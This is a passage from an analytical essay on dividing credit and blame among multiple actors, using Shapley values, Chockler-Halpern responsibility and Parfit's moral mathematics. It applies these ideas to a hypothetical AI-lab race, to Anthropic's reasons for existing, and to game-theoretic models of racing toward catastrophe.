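A could therefore improve its record by describing its rivals as a bloc. C could improve its own share from −10 to −3 by describing A and B as one. In Sempere's vaccination example, the charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The charity's cost per vaccination rises from 40 cents to $2.20, although it sent the same reminders to the same parents. In elections where some voters have more votes than others, voters may gain power by merging or by splitting into several, according to *False-Name Manipulations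 in Weighted Voting Games* (2014).

The best reply is to choose the actors before calculating, according to who can make separate decisions. B and C should count as two actors if they have different owners and either could leave the race without the other's consent, but as one if the same parent company controls both. This rule settles many cases but not all. A government can be one decision-maker when it signs a treaty and a dozen when its ministries argue over a budget. In such cases, an evaluator can at least calculate the shares under more than one reasonable list of actors and see whether the verdict changes.

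### Worlds that could not have existed

The formula averages over every combination of actors, including some that could never have occurred. The use of Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models faces the same criticism. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) explains that most algorithms for this purpose treat a model's inputs as independent and so give weight to combinations that may be impossible. For example, a model might have to assess a six-year-old who is a grandparent.

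If C entered the race only because of A's early success, a world with C but without A could not have come about. An evaluator can replace each impossible world with what would have existed in its place. "C alone" becomes an empty world, worth 0, and "B and C" becomes B alone, worth 4. This correction changes the shares a great deal:

| How the evaluator describes the firms | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
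| Three independent firms | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Three firms, but C exists only if A does | −8.7 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

A now gets the largest share of the blame, because it is partly responsible for the harm C does. B, which would have been alone without A, gets the smallest share.

The correction makes the answer more realistic but harder to find. The evaluator needs to know why each company entered, and founders have reasons to give flattering accounts of their motives. Each extra actor also doubles the number of combinations, so a race among ten companies has 1,024 possible worlds, and almost nobody will have good evidence about most of them.

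### Why credit is a poor guide to some choices

Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 for the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice can either complete that project, which produces 15 units, or fund a separate one that produces 10. If she counts only her Shapley share of the joint project, 7.5 units, she will choose the separate project and the world will lose 5 units. If she counts her individual impact, which is all 15 units because the joint project needs her money to go ahead, she will correctly choose the joint project.

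A defender of shares can reply that Alice has misapplied them, because only people whose decisions are still open should count as actors, and Bob has already decided. Alice is then the only actor, so her share is all 15 units. This reply works, but only by reducing the Shapley value to individual impact.

The effective altruism movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Manheim argued in a post that because its donors and charities count only their individual impact, they compete for credit with people who share their goals. Three Western companies had Covid vaccines by the end of 2020, so each vaccine can seem to have made little difference.

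Suppose three such teams each had an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each would have a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed, so its expected individual impact would be 12.5 percent of a vaccine's value. The three impacts add up to 37.5 percent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. If a vaccine were worth three times what each team would spend, each team's expected individual impact would be only 0.375 times its cost. All three might give up, even though one team working alone would produce an expected benefit of 1.5 times its cost.

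A critic answered that the 12.5 percent applies only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are about to give up for the same reason, the figure is wrong, and a team that expects to be alone should use 50 percent. Three teams with the same goal could also agree on how many should try, without calculating anyone's share. Critics also pointed to Derek Parfit's argument against dividing a total into shares.

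Manheim accepted that individual impact is the right measure for someone who decides last, but doubted that large donors ever do. They give every year, and other funders adjust to what they do. A donor who always lets others pay first may find that the others stop paying.

Another critic objected that people who maximise their own shares might do redundant work for the credit, while people who maximise the sum of everyone's shares are maximising total value and don't need the shares. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but thought the advice to make better estimates of the alternatives did not explain how people who depend on one another's choices should cooperate.

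The right figure depends on its purpose. If A's owners used its Shapley share of 0 to decide whether to close, they would wrongly conclude that closing would make no difference, when it would make the world worse by 4. But if a government wanted the three firms to pay for the 20 units of harm they have done, charging them by individual impact would leave it 4 short, because it would collect 10 each from B and C and pay 4 to A. Charging them by Shapley share would cover all 20 units.

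### Responsibility that does not have to add up

Two people can each be fully responsible for something, and then there is nothing to divide. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, built a measure that allows this. An actor's degree of responsibility for an event is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event depended on that actor. If no such change would make it depend on the actor, the degree is 0.

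Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each have a degree of 1. By this measure, Alice and Bob each have a degree of 1 for their joint project, and the ten people who published the harmful model have 1/10 each.

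This measure corrects the but-for test in cases of overdetermination. The two people who lit the fires that destroyed a house each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whereas the but-for test would clear both. American law can be stricter. Under joint and several liability, the owner may recover the whole loss from either person, which matters if the other has no money.

However, the measure can ignore how many people contributed to an outcome. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second is arguably less responsible because 99 other people voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern saw this as a weakness, and Halpern began work on a version that uses the Shapley value, which would give the two voters shares of 1 and 1/100.

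The measure applies only to events that either happen or don't, so it also depends heavily on how someone describes the harm. One possible event is that the three racing firms leave the world worse than it would be with none of them. No single firm's exit would prevent this, but if one firm had already left, the exit of either remaining firm would. All three therefore have a degree of 1/2. Another possible event is that the firms do more than 10 units of harm. B's exit alone would prevent this, and so would C's, so each has a degree of 1. A's exit would never prevent it, so A has a degree of 0. A's critics will prefer the first description and its employees the second, but the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

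How someone describes the actors can also change how much responsibility each one gets. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. If the first voter could have split the 8 votes evenly between the candidates, the second voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/2. If the first voter has to cast all 8 votes together, the second voter's degree is 0, because the other 3 votes could never change the result.

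Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the actor thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may instead consider what a person ought to have believed. Under that standard, a doctor can't escape blame by not knowing a drug's well-known dangers.

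### Blame for failing to cooperate

A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's own choice made almost no difference, so a measure that counts only what each could have changed alone puts each one's blame close to zero, even though the group is plainly to blame.

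Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with the group instead. They compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been costly:

group blame = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (K − extra cost) / K.

The evaluator chooses K, and a larger K means that cost reduces blame less. The group's blame is the highest result that any alternative gives. Suppose the fishermen could have agreed on fines that would have cut the chance of disaster from 100 percent to 20 percent, at a cost of a quarter of K. Their group blame would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordinating might have cost nearly as much as K, and the blame would be close to zero.

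The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members, so 100 similar fishermen would get 0.006 each. Members who could have helped with less sacrifice get more. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that all its members think should pass. Friedenberg and Halpern compare two members who voted no and have the same beliefs, but one would have lost 2,000 units by changing her vote and the other only 500. Based on either member's beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.39, but the first member's own blame is about 0.07 and the second's is about 0.12.

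By this measure, companies that could easily have agreed to slow down but did not would bear more blame than companies that could not talk to one another, even if their races did equal damage. It is hard to estimate how easily companies could have agreed, because each has a reason to say afterwards that its rivals would have broken any agreement.

Friedenberg and Halpern also discuss the philosopher Cooper, who denied that a group's responsibility can always be divided among its members. Cooper compared it to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so no one can say how much of it comes from the carrots. If Cooper is right, the condition that shares must add up to the total fails for some kinds of blame, and a group can be to blame for a harm even when none of its members is.

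## Can each company act rightly while all of them together act wrongly?

If a group can be to blame when none of its members is, a company might be able to defend its own conduct but not its industry's. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with examples about miners and gunmen. Much of the argument goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit (1984) answered people who excuse themselves by saying that their own act makes no difference. The mistakes are to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves, to look only at the effects of single acts, and to ignore effects because they are improbable, very small or too small to notice.

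Most people in the debate test their ideas on act consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the available one that leads to the best outcome. The debate also matters to people who don't accept this theory, since almost everyone thinks consequences count for something.

### Sharing out a rescue

Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise the lift and save all the miners. Five people could go, but one of them could instead save ten other people single-handedly. If all five go, each one's share of the rescue is 20 lives. A rescuer who compared that share with the ten lives would join the other four, and the ten people would die unnecessarily.

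Parfit considered subtracting whatever the fifth rescuer takes from the others' shares. Four rescuers would have had shares of 25 lives each. The fifth lowers each of those shares by 5, and the total loss of 20 cancels the fifth's own share of 20, leaving 0. This gives the right answer here but fails in another case. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, the lift needs all of them, and one could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the hundred miners is only 25, so the rescuer would go elsewhere, and 50 more people would die than had to. To avoid this, the rescuer must also add the 75 lives that the other three could not have saved alone. The total is then 100, but the rescuer is no longer counting shares, only comparing what happens with and without their help.

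Parfit concluded that an act benefits people only if they end up better off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. This is individual impact applied to a single act. In ordinary speech, by contrast, a doctor who saves a patient's life benefits the patient even if a colleague would certainly have done it otherwise. Parfit thought that if a rescuer could save either a life that someone else would certainly save or another person's arm that nobody else could save, the rescuer should save the arm.

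In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) had already argued similarly against dividing the credit equally among participants. In the example, a hundred people can each do 1 unit of good alone, or join a project that needs 60 of them and is worth 110 units. If 99 have joined, the last person's share would be 1.1 units, so that person would join too, even though the project already has 39 more people than it needs.

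The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) took up the argument again in reply to the philosopher Leif Wenar. Wenar had asked whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a boy in Malawi, since the net's inventors and the boy's mother also helped. The post argued that the donor can claim full credit for saving him, and so can everyone else without whom the boy would have died. If credit had to be shared, it objected, paying for medicine would do twice as much good if a robot delivered it instead of a person, because the robot would take no credit.

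A reader answered that Wenar was discussing how to divide credit, while Parfit was discussing how to decide what to do. This distinction largely resolves the dispute, and it is also the best defence of Shapley shares. A donor deciding whether to give should count the whole life saved if saving it depends on the gift, but adding up everyone's claims would count the same life several times.

The post also discusses a choice like the one Alice and Bob faced as donors, in which each of four rescuers could save 50 people alone. If the other three will go to the platform regardless, joining them saves 100 people and leaving saves 50, so each is right to join. But if all four are in that position, they save 100 people when they could have saved 200, even though none of them has miscalculated.

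### Two people who shoot at once

Judging each act only by the difference it makes also gives the wrong answer when a harm is overdetermined. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither of them harms him by Parfit's definition, and neither causes his death under the but-for test. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore proposed that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

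This principle needs a rule about who belongs to the set. The man would have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose X has tricked the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save another person's life only by doing something that kills the man at once. The man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so the smallest group is just X. The rule excludes Y, even though Y kills the man, and Parfit thought that Y acts rightly.

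Sometimes there is no single smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, the miners would have died if any two of them had stayed away, and there are ten such pairs. The same problem arises with the three racing firms. If only one left, the world would still be no better than a world with none of the firms, but it would be better if any two left. A's critics can therefore say that A and B together do the harm, while A can say that B and C do. In cases like this, Parfit turned to what each person knew or had reason to believe when acting.

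### Two buttons

In Regan's central example, nobody's help is surplus. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and cannot influence each other. The value of the outcome depends on what both do:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Each has therefore done the best thing possible given what the other did, as act consequentialism requires, yet they have missed the outcome worth 10. Regan showed that a group can always produce its best outcome while every member follows the theory, but that following it does not guarantee that outcome.

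*Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) describes a less artificial version. Two surgeons who can operate only as a team lose each other on a crowded platform. If both board the first train, they will save ten lives. If both wait for the second, they will save two, and if they take different trains, they will save none. If both take the second train, each has made the best choice given the other's, but together they save eight fewer lives than they could have.

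An act consequentialist may reply that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. Regan agreed, but denied that this follows from act consequentialism, which requires Whiff not to push whenever Poof will not. Requiring everyone to do their part in the best possible pattern, whatever others do, would not solve the problem. If Poof does not push, Whiff's pushing would reduce the value of the outcome from 6 to 0.

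In Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, people first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate. They then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave.

### Parfit's change of mind

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that he had been wrong to object to looking only at single acts. He now thought that people deciding what to do never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does.

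He relied on a distinction between objective and subjective rightness. An act is objectively right if it would be right given all the facts, and subjectively right if it is right given what the person has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are together in one of two flooded shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. On the evidence, rescuers should close the third gate, because either of the others would save only five on average. Yet they can be certain that the third gate is not the best choice given the facts. People can act only on the evidence they have, so subjective rightness should guide their decisions and determine whether they deserve blame.

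Parfit accepted that, judged by the facts, a group can act wrongly when its members do not. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly, because neither could have improved the outcome alone, but the pair acts wrongly, because together they could have. This is no more contradictory than saying that several people are each weak but strong together. Poof's choice is part of the circumstances when Whiff asks "What should I do?", but not when Whiff asks "What should we do?"

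This claim about the pair does not imply that anyone deserves blame, since Parfit thought only individuals can deserve it. It does not guide anyone's decision either, because only individuals decide. Whiff needs to estimate p, the chance that Poof will push. Pushing is worth 10p on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 3/8. Since 10 is clearly the best result, each can reasonably expect the other to aim for it. They may still fail to reach it, for example if a joker has convinced each of them that the other will not push.

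Parfit treated the two gunmen in the same way. They acted wrongly together, but in the objective sense neither did so individually. If each believed he was killing a man who would otherwise have lived, each is as guilty as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because he made the other's shot more likely. Parfit added that blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, so two murderers do not each deserve half the blame of one.

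### Flat valleys and lower peaks

Parfit pictured the possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Each person alone can move only along a row or a column, while the two together can also move diagonally. The gunmen are in a flat valley. If only one holds his fire, nothing changes, but if both do, they reach higher ground. Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak when neither pushes. They could reach higher ground by both pushing, but if only one pushes, they go down.

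In a flat valley, trying to reach the better outcome does no harm, so even the slightest chance that enough others will try is reason to try. The ten people in Sempere's example who each published the same harmful language model were in a flat valley, so each should have held back unless they were certain that someone else would publish it. On a lower peak, a failed attempt does harm, so a slight chance is not enough. Whiff, for example, should push only if there is at least a 3/8 chance that Poof will push.

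Parfit noticed that when acting alone would change nothing, adding a small loss makes it worse than doing nothing, even if everyone acting together would be best. If a single push lowered the value only from 6 to 5.9, Whiff should push whenever Poof is more than about 2.4 percent likely to push. Someone who says that acting alone would make things worse may therefore be right but still have a weak excuse, because the loss might be tiny compared with what the group could gain.

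Parfit considered only cases in which everyone is in the same position, but the three firms are in different positions. The actual world is worth −20. A's exit would make it worse, while B's or C's would improve it. If welfare is all that counts, A acts rightly by staying and the other two act wrongly. The three also act wrongly together, since without the race they could have produced a world worth 12. If either B or C left, A's exit would then improve the world too.

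Suppose the three firms are choosing whether to slow down instead of whether to leave. If one firm slows down alone, it loses customers to its hastier rivals, and the value falls from −20 to −22. If all three slow down, the value rises to 12. Each firm then acts rightly by hurrying, given that the others hurry, but together they act wrongly. If the hastier rivals merely replaced what the slower firm gave up, the value would stay at −20 when one firm slowed down alone. Each firm should then slow down unless it was certain that the others would not.

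### Does the group add anything?

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) argues that people on a lower peak can together do something wrong even when each of them has acted rightly. In the paper's example, two industrialists each own a supply of a chemical that would reverse global warming if both released it. If neither does, millions of people will die. If only one does, the chemical will cause a far worse catastrophe. Both stubbornly refuse. Each is right not to release the chemical alone, but together they could prevent the deaths and choose not to. Dietz quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson, who said that similar cases differ from floods because people do something wrong in them. Dietz concludes that the pair has a reason to release the chemical, beyond any reasons either industrialist has alone.

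Dietz argues that this reason gives an individual a reason to take part only if the others will do their parts. Christopher Woodard thinks that some reason can remain even when others refuse. Dietz replies with a case in which a million lives are in danger. Two people will save everyone if both choose B, a hundred people if both choose A, and no one if they choose differently. Suppose one of them will choose A. If the other's reason to follow the best joint plan is even a thousandth as strong as the pair's reason, it counts for as much as 1,000 lives. That outweighs the hundred people the second person could save by choosing A, so the second person would choose B and save no one. Woodard does not commit to any such proportion, but Dietz sees no principled way for him to avoid the problem.

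Jackson held that if a group does something right, each member's part in it is right too. Dietz objects that members can have reasons of their own. For example, two people are on their way to save two strangers when one learns that her own child is in danger. The pair may have most reason to save the strangers, but the parent should save her child.

Dietz also reaches a conclusion close to Parfit's, that when others are willing to cooperate, a group's general reasons to do good never change what a member ought to do. If a life depends on the member's part, the member already has a reason to save it, so adding the group's reason would count that life twice. Dietz thinks claims about what a group ought to do are still worth making, and that a group's other reasons can affect its members' duties. Parfit regarded claims about what a group ought to do as an optional addition to his theory, which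 he would drop if it made no sense to treat a group as a moral agent. They therefore disagree about how to describe a failure like the industrialists', which hardly affects what each industrialist should do.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that an individual act that made no difference may still be wrong because of its causal role. Each gunman's bullet helped to cause the death, while Fred Astaire did nothing to cause it. If this is why the shooting was wrong, we don't have to believe that merely belonging to a group can make an act wrong. We also need causal links to say who belongs to the group. On this account, a firm that drove a race cannot clear itself by showing that the race would have gone on without it, but a firm is not responsible merely because it is in the same industry.

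In his 1988 draft, Parfit rules this out because he thought killing was wrong only if it shortened the victim's life. One of Dietz's examples gives Parfit's view some support. A doctor could give two dying patients a drug they have refused. It would kill them painlessly at the exact moment their disease would have, but make their organs safe to transplant, which would save someone else. Dietz thinks it is at least debatable whether the doctor should do this, although people normally find killing unacceptable even when it would prevent other deaths. If Dietz is right, causing a death matters less when the victim would have died at the same moment anyway.

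### Small contributions to large harms

Many harms grow a little with each contribution. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the torturers cause severe pain. One explanation of why each torturer acts wrongly is that each slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, and these increases add up. Another is that each belongs to a group that does great harm. In 1984 Parfit recommended the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

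By 1988 Parfit preferred the explanation about single acts. He imagined a day when lightning has set the torturers' machines halfway and a torturer's nephew, with nobody else at work, presses a button. Pressing it affects the victims exactly as it would if other torturers had set the machines, and he thought the moral objection was the same.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends looking at single acts, but doubts that pain can get worse without anyone noticing. Kagan looks for thresholds instead, using the same reasoning that 80,000 Hours applied to a single job applicant. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so that most purchases have no effect, but every twenty-fifth leads a farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will be the twenty-fifth harms one chicken on average. More generally, if n similar acts together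 cause harm B, and one unknown act triggers it, each act has an expected harm of B/n.

Equal division would give the same figure, but Kagan reaches it by asking what each act might change. He rejects equal division for the same reason Parfit does. He is also wary of group duties, because it is unclear whether each member inherits them, or what a member should do when a group duty conflicts with an individual one.

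Thresholds are harder to find in the torture case. Chappell argues that they must exist because the first and last states in the series feel different, so at least two neighbouring states must also feel different, even if the victim cannot tell them apart. One of Julia Nefsky's objections to Kagan's solution is that a series of small steps need not contain any sharp point at which the harm gets worse, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald.

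Mark Budolfson's objection applies even when there are sharp thresholds. Waste and slack in a supply chain can make a single purchase much less likely to change an order than the average effect of a purchase suggests. Kagan's own example shows that the customer's knowledge also matters. In it, a light above the counter turns from green to yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A customer who sees a green light knows that buying a chicken will do no harm, whatever the average effect is.

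The expected harm of an act equals the average harm only when the person has no special information about where the threshold lies. That may be true of a shopper, but a firm with two rivals usually knows who they are, what they have announced and how quickly they could serve its customers. It has to estimate what they would do, as a mine owner has to estimate how much coal other mines would supply. It cannot simply assume that it is responsible for a third of the expected harm, or for none of it.

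### When a firm's exit would make things worse

Suppose A's directors correctly say that closing the firm would make the world worse. On Parfit's later view, A acts rightly by staying open, at least if closing is the only alternative. But A may have other choices. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that people who have done the best they could alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. If A could have persuaded B to slow down but said nothing, it did not do the best it could, and a critic can say so without appealing to any group duty.

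Dietz's condition also limits the defence. A has no reason to slow down alone if that would only make the outcome worse, but it does have a reason to do its part if B and C are ready to slow down and the plan can't work without A. Under Regan's theory, the directors would also have to find out whether B and C were willing before treating their refusal as a fact. If Petersson is right that an act's causal role can make it wrong, A may have acted wrongly by launching products that helped speed up the race, even though closing today would do harm.

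A's directors can consistently say that A is right to stay and that the three firms are acting wrongly together. B's directors cannot defend staying in the same way, because the world would be better if B left. They might sincerely believe otherwise, especially if they earn their living from the firm. But on Parfit's definition, an act is subjectively right only if it fits what the person has reason to believe, so a sincere but unreasonable forecast would not justify staying.

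## Is a careful AI company good for the world?

Anthropic is the real counterpart of Firm A, the careful company in the invented race. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and said they would put safety first. It now sells Claude, one of the most capable AI systems, while warning that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Askell and Carlsmith call this "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that, by working carefully, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. This claim is about the company's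 individual impact, so it could be true even if the AI industry as a whole does great harm.

The argument depends on whose actions "regardless" refers to. AI may be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would build it. It is much less clear whether AI is coming regardless of what all three companies do, and it won't come if nobody builds it.

Anthropic's rivals have reasoned the same way. In a 2015 email later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google already owned DeepMind, and Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that year. Six years later, Anthropic's founders decided that OpenAI needed a more careful competitor. Each decision may have been right given who was already racing, but together they increased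 the number of leading laboratories from one to three. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### What would disappear with Anthropic

If Anthropic alone disappeared, some safety research would be lost. Many of its researchers would do similar work elsewhere, so not all of their work would be lost, but a more hurried employer might give them less time or computing power. Some of Anthropic's methods have also spread. In May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards to keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies now use similar classifiers.

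The world would also lose some restricted releases. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Without Anthropic, neither Mythos nor Glasswing would have existed, so Glasswing partly protected people from a danger that Anthropic had created. Its counterfactual benefit is the head start it gave defenders before the next company reaches the same ability. That head start could be worth a lot if the next company would have released its model to everyone at once, and much less if it would have run a similar programme.

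Anthropic's lobbying would disappear too. Amodei credits the company with helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about risks. Legislators might have passed them anyway, but a bill is probably easier to pass when one large developer supports it than when the whole industry opposes it.

On the other side, Anthropic brings a great deal of money into the race. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion, most of it still unspent, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Its exit would not remove all of that computing power, though. When a large buyer leaves a market, the price falls and other buyers purchase more. The share they take up is

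|e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|),

which is the formula for a departing supplier with supply and demand exchanged. If chip makers cannot change their output within a year, e_s is zero and Anthropic's rivals would get all its chips. Over several years, chip makers would respond to the lower price by building fewer factories, so the race would have less computing power than it does now.

If Anthropic left the race, at least some of its skilled staff would move to rivals. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind would also have one fewer competitor, and no rival could make up for that. How much this loss of competition matters depends on how strongly competition discourages caution.

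### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that more competitors mean less caution. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI turns out well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

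A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams have an enmity of 1 and know one another's skill, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.1. It would have only about a 10 percent chance of success, but it gets nothing by losing. So the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is

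s = lead / e, or 1 if that is smaller.

Adding teams makes this worse because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). The model gives these average chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
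|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increased the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. The danger shrinks if skill matters much more than haste, or if the teams mind losing less (lower enmity). With an enmity of 0.5 and no information, two teams would take no risks.

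The model does not directly show whether a careful newcomer does harm, because all its teams have the same enmity. But its logic extends easily to teams with different enmities. The leader has to worry only about followers who would cut corners to win. A newcomer with an enmity of 0.1 that is 0.2 behind puts no pressure on the leader, since 0.2/0.1 is more than 1. However, a careful team that takes the lead is no safer than a ruthless one in its place, because its followers' enmity determines how careful it can be without losing the lead.

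A company's willingness to let somebody else win therefore matters more than its good intentions. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Anthropic's enmity seems to depend on the rival. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which suggests high enmity towards them but gives little indication of how the company would feel if Google won.

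### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

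Delay gives safety research time to catch up. A lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the accumulated danger by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows with the number of rivals who might take the prize. With three labs, it comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If the labs set a single pace together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

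In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. If three labs kept to a common pace, it would fall to 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real risk. Gan also assumes that, at any given common pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are, so an extra lab does harm only by making the others hurry. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may race less hard once there are more than three, but total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tried.

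Gan's labs are all equally careful, each using 5 percent of its computing power for safety, but the model can still give a rough idea of how much good a careful newcomer would have to do. If all three labs used 25 percent for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, almost the same as with two labs using 5 percent. So a third lab would roughly make up for the pressure it added if it used five times as much for safety as the others had and persuaded both of them to do the same. If they imitated it less, the world would be better off without it. These figures are illustrative, and the break-even point would change with a different assumption about how productive safety research is.

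Other models give different answers about whether rivals always race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however bad a catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hurt them equally whoever caused it, so only the fear of losing affects their decision.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a less gloomy conclusion. In its model, two firms continually choose their speeds while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, racing is no longer stable, and even firms that care only about profit can hold back, because each would rather keep its future income than risk losing everything. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety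 research is faster and when firms don't hide new capabilities from each other.

The models differ mainly on whether holding back makes anyone safer. It does if the rival would rather hold back too, but not if the rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. A company could help make a rival willing to hold back by publishing safety research and being open about its unreleased models, which Anthropic says it does. But Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms do not affect how quickly safety research advances, so it does not measure how much one careful firm could contribute.

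*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. People playing a simplified race responded to how their opponent had just behaved, and those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. If companies behave similarly, a careful company sets a good example for its rivals but makes them more reckless when it overtakes them. Amodei thinks Anthropic has more influence over its rivals' practices when it leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

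### Did newcomers speed the field up?

Much of the best-documented acceleration happened before Anthropic existed or at another company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-3, the largest language model of its time, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on it. The journalist Karen Hao reported in a history of OpenAI that the release of GPT-3 in June 2020 led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and increased interest in them at Google, Facebook and several Chinese companies. But most executives and investors did not commit huge sums until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then merged its two AI labs and hurried to compete.

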